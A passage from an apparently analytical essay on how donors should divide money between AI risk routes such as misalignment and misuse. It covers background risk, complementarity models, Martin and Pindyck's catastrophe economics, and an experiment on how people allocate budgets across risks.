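| Total risk of 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk of 20%, programme affects this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |

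For comparison, Thorstad put the best work in global health at about $100 per life-year. At a total risk of 1 per cent, his correction makes no difference, because 1 ÷ r² then equals the number of centuries in a million years (10,000). At 20 per cent, it multiplies the cost by about 400.

Thorstad assumed for simplicity that biological and other catastrophes never strike in the same century, so he added the risks within a century instead of multiplying the chances of survival. His discount therefore comes entirely from risks in later centuries. A fuller estimate would also include the survival product, which covers the other routes in the same period. It would multiply the gain in the chance of surviving misalignment by the chance of surviving misuse and governance failures, and then by the value of the future that follows.

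If every AI route leads to the same kind of future, this last factor is the same for each and cancels when the donor compares misalignment with misuse. Thorstad's argument then affects only the choice between AI and a cause such as malaria. But some work may also make later centuries safer. In his model with r at 20 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1v, and removing a tenth of the risk in every century is worth about 0.56v. An institution that restrained dangerous technology for many centuries could therefore be worth more than a technical fix that works once. Thorstad doubted that anyone can found an institution that lasts so long.

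This result depends mainly on the assumption that risk stays constant. Many people who worry about existential risk think humanity is passing through a dangerous period, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils", and will be much safer if it survives. He accepted that this could make reducing risk now very valuable again. If risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160v. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same work is worth 0.1v. He compared someone who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die and does better to enjoy the time left.

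Thorstad was sceptical that safety will come so soon, and he examined arguments that humanity will grow wiser or will spend more on safety as it grows richer. His analysis has a large omission for a donor thinking about AI, because he set aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage other risks.

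*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) bases its reply on uncertainty about this point. Anyone who gives a non-trivial probability to a future with almost no extinction risk must include that future in the average, and some estimates put the number of lives it could hold at 10⁵². Thorstad's corrections, which lower the value by a few orders of magnitude, then make little difference. Even in his own model, a 1 per cent chance of the 160v case and a 99 per cent chance of the 0.1v case average about 1.7v, which is 17 times the pessimistic figure. The reply succeeds if we maximise expected value, but it will not persuade people who refuse to base their decisions on a small chance of an enormous payoff.

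### How many things can cost a tenth of the future?

Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment, made a related argument in an interview with the research group AI Impacts. Few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's expected value, because many such dangers would leave hardly any. A hundred would leave 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one part in 38,000. He took this as a reason to doubt at the outset that any particular danger is so large. After considering the arguments about AI, he still put the loss from misalignment at roughly 10 per cent, and thought that concerted effort might halve it. On AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, he put the loss at 10 or 20 per cent.

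Several readers of a summary of the first interview asked why the future must have much value left. One imagined a series of weapons that each destroy 90 per cent of what remains, taking the value from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1, without ever reaching zero. Such a world is mathematically possible. Christiano's argument shows only that we cannot expect both many large risks and a valuable future.

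Another reader defended a weaker version as advice about decisions. Suppose we are unsure whether the world is fragile, with a hundred such dangers, or robust, with none. Our work will achieve far more if the world is robust, so we should mostly plan for that case, even though doing so does not make it more likely. The same reasoning applies to the three AI routes. Say the chance of surviving each of the other two routes is equally likely to be 0.9 for both or 0.2 for both. A point gained on misalignment then adds 0.81 points to overall survival in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The average is 0.425, with 95 per cent of it from the first case. An analyst who used the average survival of 0.55 for each route and treated the routes as independent would get 0.30, about 30 per cent too low. When the same institutions or habits protect against several routes, background risk therefore reduces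 the value of work on one route by less than the separate averages imply.

A different reply concerned what other people will do. Suppose that AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would each be certain to end civilisation if nobody worked on them. Civilisation would then survive only if all three were solved. In that case, Christiano's argument is a reason to work on the other risks too, but a poor reason to abandon all three and fund something unrelated. The reader compared this to a rescue in which Amy performs CPR on a drowning victim while Bob calls an ambulance. The victim would have died if either had been absent, so each can truthfully claim to have saved a life.

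This reply is sound for a group that can coordinate, but a single donor still needs to know whether the others will act. The b and c in the survival product are the chances of eventually surviving each route, so they should include the effect of work that people will do later. A route that looks badly protected today may attract governments and companies once the danger is obvious, and their work would raise the value of what the donor funds on another route now. If nobody is going to reduce the risk on the other routes, the donor's work is worth little.

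### Catastrophes that leave people poorer

Martin and Pindyck (2015) found in *Averting Catastrophes* that society is willing to pay more to avert one catastrophe when it also faces others, which seems to contradict the survival product. They also found that it can be wrong to avert every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

Their model describes an economy in which consumption grows steadily. Several kinds of catastrophe strike at random, independently of one another, and each permanently cuts consumption by some fraction. People get less satisfaction from an extra dollar as they become richer, and γ (gamma), called risk aversion, sets how quickly that satisfaction falls. The benefit of averting one kind of catastrophe is w, the largest share of consumption that society would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is t, the share of consumption that a permanent tax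 would have to take to pay for prevention.

With one catastrophe the rule is to avert it if w is greater than t. With several, Martin and Pindyck first convert both quantities into changes in satisfaction:

- Benefit = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1
- Cost = (1 − t)^(1−γ) − 1

If γ is 2, these simplify to w ÷ (1 − w) and t ÷ (1 − t). Society should then choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

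(1 + the sum of the benefits) ÷ (the product of 1 + cost for each)

Benefits add, but costs multiply, since each new tax falls on people whom the earlier taxes have already made poorer.

In one of their examples, society would pay half its consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it costs a third of consumption. Society would pay three-eighths to avert each of the other two, each of which costs a fifth to avert. When γ is 2, averting the first has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, and averting each of the others has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25.

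| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1 |
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |

Averting any one of the three catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test on its own, and the first would be the best choice if society could avert only one. Yet the best policy is to avert the other two and not the first. To be worth adding to a set, a catastrophe needs a ratio of benefit to cost greater than 1 plus the benefits already in the set. With the other two in the set, the required ratio is 2.2, and the first has a ratio of only 2. Picking the best project and then adding the next best would not have led to this policy.

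When the rule is applied to rough figures for seven real threats, each of which passed its own test, society should leave out earthquakes and a climate catastrophe if γ is 2. If γ is 4, it should still leave out earthquakes, along with bioterrorism and storms, but include climate. If γ is 1, the problem is separable and the ordinary test works for every catastrophe.

Two effects other than the survival product produce these results. Assuming that prevention is free isolates the effect on consumption. Martin and Pindyck give a simpler example in which two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each halves consumption from then on. They measure welfare as the sum of −1/consumption today and at the later date, which corresponds to γ = 2. The last column below instead shows two independent dangers that each halve the chance of survival.

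| Dangers averted | Welfare when each one halves consumption | Chance of survival when each one halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 25% |
| One | −3 | 50% |
| Both | −2 | 100% |

Averting the first danger adds 2 units of welfare and averting the second adds 1, because a richer society suffers less from a given proportional loss. In the last column, the first adds 25 points and the second adds 50. The same two dangers are therefore substitutes if people survive them but end up poorer, and complements if either could end everything. This also explains the disagreement over background risk. In the consumption model, society would give up 40 per cent of its consumption to avert one catastrophe if the other is coming, and 33 per cent if it isn't.

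The cost effect appears when prevention is expensive. If averting each of two identical catastrophes takes 35 per cent of current and future consumption, welfare is −5 if society averts neither, −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both. Society should therefore avert only one, even though it would pay up to 40 per cent of consumption to avert either one alone.

This cost effect matters little to the donor's choice. The two routes together receive $110 million a year, about a millionth of world output, and Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary test when projects are few and small relative to the economy. Their warning would apply to a policy such as halting AI development worldwide, which could noticeably reduce society's future consumption. Whether the consumption effect applies depends on the kind of catastrophe. Their model would cover a misuse of AI that wrecked several economies,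 but a permanent takeover by misaligned AI belongs in the survival product.

### Catastrophes that kill

Martin and Pindyck's later paper, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), adds catastrophes that kill a fraction of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. It values each death at about seven times lifetime consumption, the average implied by the sums people accept for small risks to their lives. Averting a pandemic like that of 1918, with a 2 per cent chance each year, would then be worth about 10 per cent of consumption. Roughly 40 per cent of that figure comes from the background risk of economic collapses, so other dangers still raise the value of preventing this one.

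Their 2015 decision rule no longer holds here because deaths divide the population into two groups with different levels of welfare, so society has to calculate and compare the results of every possible policy. Willingness to pay is still not additive, since the most society would pay to avert both dangers is always less than the sum of what it would pay to avert each one alone.

These results do not extend to extinction, because in the model some people always survive and go on consuming. The valuation of deaths also becomes doubtful when very many people die. Applied to everyone in the United States, it gives a total of about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of the country's output over the next 40 years.

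Martin and Pindyck mention what earlier economists named the "dead anyway" effect. People who will probably die pay more for a small improvement in their chances, because they are unlikely to be around to enjoy the money. Martin and Pindyck leave this effect out of their estimates by setting the chance of death close to zero, but it matters for a donor who thinks all three AI routes are very dangerous. Low survival on the other routes reduces the value of work on misalignment, and it reduces the value of money saved for use after the dangerous period in the same way. Malaria nets bought this year do much of their good before any catastrophe could happen. High background risk therefore weakens the case for funding AI work over malaria nets far more than it weakens the case for funding AI work over saving the money.

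## Formal models: how complementarity changes the ranking of routes

The survival product gives the value of making one route safer, but a dollar may buy far more safety on one route than on another. Bankman-Fried (2015) argued in *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* that this difference often should not affect how donors divide a budget. If several factors multiply, and each grows in proportion to the money spent on it, the best policy is to spend the same amount on each, regardless of how much a dollar adds to each one.

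### Why prices drop out

His example is a duel between two characters in a video game. They strike each other continuously until one dies, so the time a character needs to win is the opponent's health divided by the character's own damage per second. The character with the larger product of damage and health always wins. Before the fight, a player has $100 to spend on $1 swords, which each add 5 damage per second, and $1 shields, which each add 20 health. Fifty of each give 250 damage per second and 1,000 health, for a product of 250,000. Sixty swords and 40 shields give only 240,000.

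Now suppose that swords cost $10 and add 1 damage, while shields cost $1 and add 100 health. The best split is still $50 on each, because raising spending on swords from $49 to $50 multiplies damage by 50/49 whatever swords cost, and the same goes for shields and health. The player should therefore always add to whichever has received less. If attacks per second also matter, each of the three qualities should get a third of the money.

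Bankman-Fried applied this to causes by writing the expected value of the future as X × G, where X is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and G is how good the future is if we do. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, use the same product, which they call surviving times flourishing. Bankman-Fried thought X contained further factors, such as AI, global warming and bioterrorism, and that donors should by default spend comparable amounts on each. He was arguing against the claim that one cause matters 10³⁰ times as much as any other, so that nothing else is worth funding. A vast number of future people multiplies the whole product, so it raises the value of work on X and on G by the same factor.

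He listed two ways the world differs from the game. First, the chance of a catastrophe cannot fall below zero, so returns must eventually diminish. Second, the world has already spent billions on some risks, and a player who already owns $100 of swords should put the next $100 into shields. For the donor whose routes receive $100 million and $10 million, this second difference leads to the same advice as neglectedness, which is to fund route B until the budgets are equal.

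### Splitting money by elasticity

D_M_x (2018), in *When causes multiply*, extended the argument to causes that respond differently to money. The post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use to relate a country's output to its labour and capital. With spending of x on one cause and y on another, total value is

V = K × x^α × y^β

K stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The exponents α and β are elasticities, so 1 per cent more spending on the first cause raises V by about α per cent. The best split of a budget between the two causes is α to β. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first cause should get ten times as much as the second. Protection per dollar does not affect the split, because increasing it only makes K larger.

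D_M_x's example was economic and cultural progress. A poor world that put everything into its economy might end up like *Brave New World*, and one that put everything into culture would have beautiful art while people starved. D_M_x asks analysts to estimate a cause's elasticity by working out how much the whole outcome would improve if the cause's resources grew by 1 per cent, but warns that elasticities usually change with spending, so an estimate is valid only near the present level.

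The Cobb–Douglas function gives a simple formula for marginal value. One more dollar raises x by a fraction 1/x, which raises V by a fraction α/x, so

value of the next dollar = elasticity × V ÷ current spending

Suppose that both of the donor's routes have an elasticity of 0.5, with spending in millions and K equal to 1.

| Spending on A and B | V | Next million on A | Next million on B |
|---|---|---|---|
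| 100 and 10 | 31.6 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 200 and 10 | 44.7 | 0.11 | 2.24 |

When other people double the funding of route A, a million spent on route B becomes worth 41 per cent more, so the routes are complements. A million spent on B is worth ten times as much as a million spent on A before the change and twenty times as much after it. Both multiples equal the ratio of A's budget to B's, because V appears in the value of both routes and cancels when the donor compares them. Complementarity alone is therefore no objection to ranking routes by neglectedness.

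The reason is clearer in logarithms, where log V = log K + α log x + β log y. Whatever raises log V also raises V, so the donor can rank the routes as if they were separable causes with logarithmic returns. A commenter on D_M_x's post suggested that analysts could work out the ideal distribution of money and ask donors to close the gap. He doubted that this differed from the usual argument about neglectedness, and in the Cobb–Douglas case it doesn't.

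The same commenter objected that if one cause is 10⁴⁴ times as impactful as another, a proportional split gives the second cause practically nothing. This would follow if 10⁴⁴ were the ratio of the two causes' elasticities. But an elasticity 10⁴⁴ times smaller means that doubling the second cause's budget would have essentially no effect on the outcome, and a large number of future people is not evidence of that.

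### When one route cannot make up for another

In the Cobb–Douglas case, a proportional gain on one route can always offset a proportional loss on another. Such offsetting is impossible on an island protected by dykes, because the sea comes in over the lowest dyke and raising the others achieves nothing. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* takes this example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who published it in 1983.

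A standard function in economics covers both cases and everything between them. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, use a version of it to describe how individual contributions combine into a public good, meaning something that benefits everyone regardless of who paid. For two routes to catastrophe it can take the form

V = [a₁(e₁x₁)^ρ + a₂(e₂x₂)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

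Here x is spending on a route and e is the protection each dollar buys, so e × x is the route's total protection. The weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how well protection on one route can make up for a lack of it on the other.

| ρ | How the routes combine |
|---|---|
| 1 | Protection adds up, and the routes are separable |
| Close to 0 | Protection multiplies, as in the Cobb–Douglas function |
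| Very negative | Only the less protected route counts, as with the dykes |

For any ρ below 1, more spending on one route raises the value of spending on the other, so the routes are complements. Economists often reserve the word "complements" for negative ρ, where the shortage on one route matters most.

The donor's comparison follows from this function by calculus. It is a derivation from a textbook formula, and nobody has tested it on AI risk. Differentiating V with respect to x₁ gives the value of the next dollar on route 1:

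V^(1−ρ) × a₁ × e₁^ρ × x₁^(ρ−1)

The expression for route 2 is the same with the subscripts changed. Dividing one by the other cancels V^(1−ρ) and leaves

value on route 1 ÷ value on route 2 = (a₁/a₂) × (e₁/e₂)^ρ × (x₂/x₁)^(1−ρ)

The last term is neglectedness, raised to a power that grows as ρ falls. The effect of the middle term, protection per dollar, depends on the sign of ρ. When ρ is positive, higher protection per dollar raises a route's priority for the next dollars. When ρ is 0, it has no effect, as in the duel. When ρ is negative, it lowers the route's priority, because the money already spent there has made the route relatively safe.

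Take two routes with equal weights, where A receives $100 million and B receives $25 million.

| ρ | B's advantage if a dollar buys the same protection on both | B's advantage if a dollar buys eight times as much on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 16 | 2 |
| −3 | 256 | 0.5 |

If a dollar buys the same protection on both routes, stronger complementarity makes neglectedness more important. The route with less money is also less protected, and its shortage limits the result more as complementarity increases. At ρ = −1, a fourfold gap in funding already makes a dollar on B, the route with less money, worth 16 times as much as a dollar on A.

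The last column shows the opposite pattern. B now has 25 × 8 = 200 units of protection and A has 100, so A is the bottleneck despite having four times the money. The next dollar still buys eight times as much protection on B, so B remains the better choice at ρ = −1. At ρ = −2, A's greater need for protection exactly offsets B's higher protection per dollar, and at lower values of ρ a dollar does more good on A. A donor who looked only at the budgets would see a fourfold advantage for B at every value of ρ.

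The same figures show that the equal split is a special case. If someone could divide the whole $125 million from scratch, the best division would be as follows.

| ρ | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $125 million |
| 0.5 | $14 million | $111 million |
| 0 | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| −1 | $92 million | $33 million |
| −3 | $103 million | $22 million |
| Very negative | $111 million | $14 million |

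Bankman-Fried's rule is correct only in the middle row. If the routes can partly substitute for each other, most of the money should go where it buys more protection. If they cannot, the route where money buys less protection should get most of it, because that route needs more money to reach the same level.

With negative ρ and equal weights, however, the poorly funded route loses its higher ranking only if its advantage in protection per dollar is larger than the gap in funding. If route A receives $100 million and route B receives $10 million, a dollar on B would have to buy 100 times as much protection as a dollar on A to reverse the ranking at ρ = −1, and about 22 times as much at ρ = −3. It would still have to buy ten times as much when only the weaker route counts.

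*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses the same function to model an economy where AI agents work in two sectors. If useful AI services grow in devices but stay fixed in software, and the two goods are complements (negative ρ), software becomes the bottleneck and attracts workers. In a market, prices drive much of this shift, because the scarce good becomes more expensive and producing it pays better. No price rises when governance work falls behind technical research, so funders have to notice the bottleneck themselves.

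### How strong the complementarity is

Nobody can estimate ρ from past AI catastrophes, but the survival product gives some idea of its likely range. If the routes are independent and the chance of surviving each one is proportional to spending on it, ρ is 0. But the chance of surviving a route can't exceed 100 per cent, so as the route becomes safer, proportionality must break down and the route's elasticity must fall. Raising the chance of surviving one route from 95 to 100 per cent improves overall survival by only about 5 per cent, whereas raising it from 20 to 100 per cent multiplies overall survival by five.

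For a simple version of this, suppose that doubling the money doubles the odds of survival. A route with even odds, or a 50 per cent chance, would go to two to one (67 per cent) and then to four to one (80 per cent). The elasticity of overall survival with respect to spending on a route then equals the risk remaining on that route, and the donor can rank routes by

remaining risk ÷ current spending

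While both routes are very dangerous, the remaining risk on each is close to 1 and the budgets determine the ranking, as at ρ = 0. Once both are fairly safe, the risk on each is roughly inversely proportional to its protection, and the comparison matches the formula for ρ = −1. On these assumptions, independent routes behave as if ρ lay between 0 and −1, where a tenfold gap in funding is hard to outweigh. Values such as −3 fit work whose parts are nearly useless alone, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and a regulator able to act on them.

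The weak point in this defence of neglectedness is the assumption that a route without money has no protection. If governments already guard against the danger, the donor has to separate the protection that exists from the protection that the next dollar would buy. If p is a route's total protection from all sources, the comparison becomes

value on route 1 ÷ value on route 2 = (a₁/a₂) × (e₁/e₂) × (p₂/p₁)^(1−ρ)

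and the budgets no longer appear in it. Suppose that a dollar buys one unit of protection on either route. A has 100 units, all from its budget of $100 million. B has 25 units from its budget of $25 million and another 175 from other sources, for a total of 200. At ρ = 0, the next dollar on B is worth half as much as on A, and at ρ = −1 a quarter as much. Here the better-funded route wins without any difference in what money buys and without strong complementarity.

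80,000 Hours expects analysts to account for this kind of protection by lowering the solvability score. It calls work by people with other aims "indirect effort" and leaves it out of the neglectedness score because it is hard to measure. This works in the example at ρ = 0. Doubling B's own budget would raise its protection from 200 to 225 units, or 12.5 per cent, while doubling A's would raise its protection by 100 per cent. B is four times as neglected as A and an eighth as solvable, and multiplying the two gives the correct ratio of one half. An analyst who gave both routes the same solvability score would rate B four times as high as A.

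### The three factors still multiply

None of this breaks the identity behind importance, tractability and neglectedness. For any value of ρ, the value of the next dollar is the total value V, multiplied by the elasticity of V with respect to spending on the route, divided by current spending. These correspond to the three factors if the problem is the overall outcome and if tractability is the percentage improvement in that outcome for each 1 per cent increase in the route's budget. What changes is where tractability comes from. In the constant-elasticity function, the tractability of route 1 is

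a₁(e₁x₁)^ρ ÷ [a₁(e₁x₁)^ρ + a₂(e₂x₂)^ρ]

which includes the spending on route 2.

The figures below are for ρ = −3 in the earlier example, where A receives $100 million, B receives $25 million, and a dollar buys eight times as much protection on B as on A.

| | Tractability of A | Tractability of B | B's advantage per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current funding | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0.5 |
| After A's budget doubles | 1/2 | 1/2 | 8 |

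Doubling A's budget brings its protection up to B's and raises B's tractability from 1/9 to 1/2. That is an increase of 1.3 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, though nothing about route B itself has changed. B's gain in the last column is a factor of sixteen. A factor of two comes from A being less neglected, and the other factor of eight comes from the changes in tractability.

An analyst who scored each route alone would miss this. Doubling B's budget would double protection against B's own danger, and the same is true of A, so the analyst would give both routes the same tractability score before and after the change. B's advantage would then appear to be 4 before the change and 8 after it, when the correct figures are 0.5 and 8. To apply the identity correctly, the analyst has to estimate how much doubling a route's budget would improve the overall outcome with every other route at its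 current level of protection.

When a donor compares A with B, a third route cancels out, as it does in the survival product, provided it enters the function in the same way as the first two. It would not cancel if, for instance, good governance helped work on misuse more than it helped work on misalignment.

### What a single donor can change

The researcher Carl Shulman replied to D_M_x that multiplication between causes makes little practical difference, because donors rarely move the variables by much. Suppose their work cuts the risk of existential catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 90 to 91 per cent, an increase of one ninetieth. Shulman estimated that this might raise the benefits of saving lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides bed nets, by a fraction of a per cent. That would hardly affect how funders divide money between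 catastrophic risks and malaria, even though the work would save perhaps tens of millions of lives in expectation among people now alive.

Shulman thought diminishing returns were much more important, since the cost of each further percentage point of risk reduction is likely to grow many times over. He expected multiplication to matter where a group controls most of the inputs, as when an organisation chooses between hiring staff and improving the work of its current staff. D_M_x agreed, and had already noted in the post that the effective altruism community could hardly change the ratio of global spending on large causes. In most cases the calculation would only show which cause should come first.

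The reply is right that a donor can ignore a gift's side effects, since making route B slightly safer raises the value of work on A only slightly. But the chance of survival is still the product of the chances of surviving each route, so a gift's value can depend heavily on how well the other routes are already protected, even if no gift will change that protection.

Diminishing returns and complementarity are also harder to separate than the reply implies. The ratio of marginal values depends on spending raised to the power 1 − ρ. Separable routes with diminishing returns give the same ratio if η, the exponent that sets how steeply returns fall, equals 1 − ρ. A donor doesn't need to know which explanation is correct to choose between A and B, but the answer matters for comparisons with causes outside AI, because only complementarity makes the next dollar on B worth more when other people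 fund A.

The donor tool discussed under *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross Cause Fund* lets donors adjust for background risk when they compare AI with other causes. One question has a slider that discounts everything except AI work, on the grounds that a catastrophe could cut short the benefits of other work. At 100 per cent, only AI work counts. One reader found the slider baffling, partly because the underlying model should already account for such effects. The discount treats AI as a single cause, so it cannot help a donor choose between misalignment and misuse.

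Shulman also discussed D_M_x's suggestion that better methods for institutions, such as forecasting, multiply with the institutions' willingness to use them. Shulman thought that national governments' willingness would be much harder to change than the methods. This shows a limit of the advice to fund the bottleneck. When ρ is negative, the formula favours a route on which each dollar buys little, because that route is less protected. But if a dollar there buys almost nothing, work on either route has a value close to zero. The ratio between them then doesn't help the donor, who should compare both routes with other uses of the money.

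Complementarity is no reason for a small donor to split a gift. In the *Slate* article *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) argued that people who care about the recipients should give everything to the cause they think most worthy, as long as the gift is small compared with the cause. *The one charity theorem* offers an informal proof. If total good is any smooth function of the money each charity receives, a small gift changes it by approximately the sum of the amount each charity gets from the gift multiplied by that charity's marginal value. The donor maximises this sum by giving everything to the charity with the highest marginal value.

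The proof covers complements because the smooth function includes interactions between charities. If a donor gives d dollars to each of two charities, the extra benefit from their interaction is proportional to d², which is negligible when d is small. In the Cobb–Douglas example with budgets of $100 million and $10 million, giving all $100,000 to route B achieves almost twice as much as splitting it equally between the two routes. The result can fail if a charity needs a known sum to reach a threshold, or if the gift is large enough to change the marginal values.

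Large gifts are common in AI safety, where a single foundation could double a route's budget. In the earlier example, A has $100 million, B has $25 million, each dollar buys eight times as much protection on B, and ρ = −1. The next dollar does twice as much good on B, so a funder with another $75 million should start there. But once about $10 million of that has gone to B, the next dollar does equal good on either route. After that, the funder should give A almost three dollars for every dollar to B.

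| How the funder spends $75 million | A's budget | B's budget | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | $100 million | $25 million | 133 |
| Everything to B, until the budgets are equal | $100 million | $100 million | 178 |
| Best division | $148 million | $52 million | 218 |

Following the budgets picks the right first grant but achieves only about half of the possible gain. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice to groups, saying that an individual can focus on only one or two problems, but a large group should usually spread its people across problems, work out the ideal allocation, and ask which way the current one should move.

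Several funders who each support one route can also get stuck giving too little. Cornes and Hartley analyse a game in which people choose contributions separately and only the smallest contribution counts. Nobody gains by giving more than the smallest contributor, so if everyone expects the others to give little, everyone gives little. Any common level is stable, from zero up to the lowest level that any contributor would choose if they could set it for everyone. All contributors would be better off at the top of this range, but no one can move the group there alone. If larger contributions can partly make up for smaller ones, with ρ negative but finite, Cornes and Hartley find a single stable outcome under ordinary assumptions about preferences.

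The trap arises only under extreme complementarity, and the game doesn't describe AI funders exactly, since some of them support several routes. But it does show how every route could remain badly funded at once. A technical funder may wait for regulators who can use safety tests, while a governance funder waits for tests worth requiring. Equal budgets would then not show that the routes are well funded, and a funder willing to support both could do more good than you would expect from the marginal value of either alone.

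### Complementarity and diversification

The argument from complementarity differs from the argument that donors should spread their money to reduce risk, as investors do, though the two are easy to confuse. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* lists the comparison with a stock portfolio among the bad reasons for splitting a gift. The organisation agrees that the world should try many approaches to problems such as poverty, because some will fail. But it advises donors to count a charity's contribution to that variety when they judge its effectiveness, and then to give everything to the best one.

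Suppose each of two charities has an independent 50 per cent chance of having a method that works. If the method works, every $1 million saves 100 lives. A donor who gives $4 million to one charity saves either 400 lives or none, and 200 on average. Giving each charity $2 million also saves 200 lives on average, but makes it less likely that the donor saves nobody. The standard deviation falls from 200 lives to 141. Someone who cares only about the expected number of lives saved has no reason to prefer the split.

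Now suppose that a good outcome requires success on two routes, and that each $1 million spent on a route raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points, starting from zero. If the donor puts all $4 million into one route, the chance of a good outcome is zero. Splitting the money equally gives each route a 40 per cent chance of success, and the chance of a good outcome is 16 per cent. The split has a better expected result but also a higher variance, because funding only one route guarantees failure, so a donor who wanted only to reduce variance would reject the split.

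Diminishing returns are a separate reason to spread money. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a very large gift, or a gift to a very small charity, can push returns down until another charity offers more per dollar. This can happen even if causes are completely separable and the donor is indifferent to risk. A foundation that funds misalignment, misuse and governance together may therefore be responding to diminishing returns, hedging, or treating the routes as complements, and an observer can't tell which from the grants alone. If another funder enters one of these areas, a foundation that is hedging against mistakes about which route matters can keep its allocation, but one that thinks the routes are complements should recalculate.

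## An experiment on dividing resources among risks that must all be survived

To follow these formulas, a funder must work out how well each route is already protected and what more money would add. Most people judge this by intuition. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested how good that intuition is on 2,072 people in the United States. Each participant played the director of an organisation that tries to prevent existential catastrophes, and divided an imaginary $100 million among three projects, each aimed at a different disaster. They saw how likely each disaster was and how much the full $100 million would reduce that chance. The disasters were independent, and the goal was to minimise the chance that any of them would happen.

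### The best division

Let s be the chance of surviving a risk if the organisation spends nothing on it, and let a be how much spending the full budget on it would add to that chance. Elga and colleagues call a the risk's addressability. They assume that every dollar spent on a risk adds the same amount to the chance of surviving it, and that the budget is too small to remove any risk completely. The chance of surviving a risk that receives a share v of the budget is then s + a × v, and the chance of surviving all the risks is the product of these chances.

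They proved that the best division depends only on the ratio s ÷ a, which they call complacency. Money should go first to the risks with the lowest ratio. Take three risks:

| | Risk A | Risk B | Risk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival now | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Points added by the full $100 million | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Complacency (s ÷ a) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The first million spent on A raises the chance of surviving it from 10 to 10.2 per cent, an increase of one fiftieth. Because the chances multiply, the overall chance of survival also rises by a fiftieth. A million spent on B raises it by only a hundredth, and a million on C by a two-hundredth. The director should therefore start with A, although a dollar spent on B lowers the risk there by twice as many percentage points.

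Once A has received $50 million, the chance of surviving it is 20 per cent, and another million spent on A raises overall survival by a hundredth, the same as a million spent on B. The director should split the remaining $50 million equally between the two, which gives A $75 million and B $25 million in total. C gets nothing, because a million spent on it always raises overall survival by less.

A route's complacency, expressed in dollars, is what its present protection would have cost at today's price. Risk A is like a route on which someone has already spent $50 million, and risk B is like one on which someone has spent $100 million. If past spending had bought all the protection at that price, the rule would be to fund the route with the smallest budget, as in the Cobb–Douglas case. But the participants saw no budgets, so the experiment tests how people respond to protection rather than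 to neglectedness.

The rule is hard to accept because it can favour a much smaller improvement. Elga and colleagues compare two catastrophes with survival chances of 4 and 40 per cent. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent makes it 3.2 per cent. The 5-point gain is better because it more than doubles the chance it is added to, while the 40-point gain only doubles it.

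### What participants did

In November 2023, the team recruited 1,199 people for the first experiment through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed the answers of the 783 who passed an attention check. Each of them solved six problems from a set of 120 and explained each answer in writing. The best answers to the 120 problems covered the full range of ways to split a budget among three risks. Participants received $3 regardless of how well they did.

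On average, participants spread the money too evenly. The team measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same amount. The best answers had a mean entropy of 0.83, while the participants' answers had a mean of 1.03. For example, a split of $66 million, $26 million and $8 million has an entropy of 0.83, and a split of $50 million, $30 million and $20 million has one of 1.03.

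Participants also gave far too little to the risks they were least likely to survive, although they favored risks that money could reduce further about as much as they should have. Elga and colleagues described this with a simple heuristic in which people treat low survival and high addressability as separate reasons to spend and never combine them into a ratio. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average answers, against 0.74 for the best answers. The team also fitted the heuristic to the best answers, which shows how much weight each reason should have had.

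| | Weight on low survival | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Best answers | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Participants, first experiment | 0.97 | 2.39 |

Some of the evenness may come from averaging. If half the participants put everything on A and half put everything on B, the mean is an even split that nobody chose. Careless answers also pull the mean towards equality, but they should weaken both weights by a similar proportion. Participants gave addressability 80 per cent of the weight it deserved and low survival only 27 per cent, so the neglect of survival is better supported than the evenness.

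Participants also didn't simply add up the three chances of survival. That mistake would have led them to put the whole budget on the risk with the highest addressability, and their answers don't fit that pattern.

The fitted heuristic also gives an idea of how much harm the error does. For the three risks in the example, it predicts that an average participant would give about $32 million to A, $41 million to B and $27 million to C.

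| How the director spends $100 million | Overall survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 2.4% |
| Everything on B, where a dollar removes most risk | 4.8% |
| Equal shares | 6.2% |
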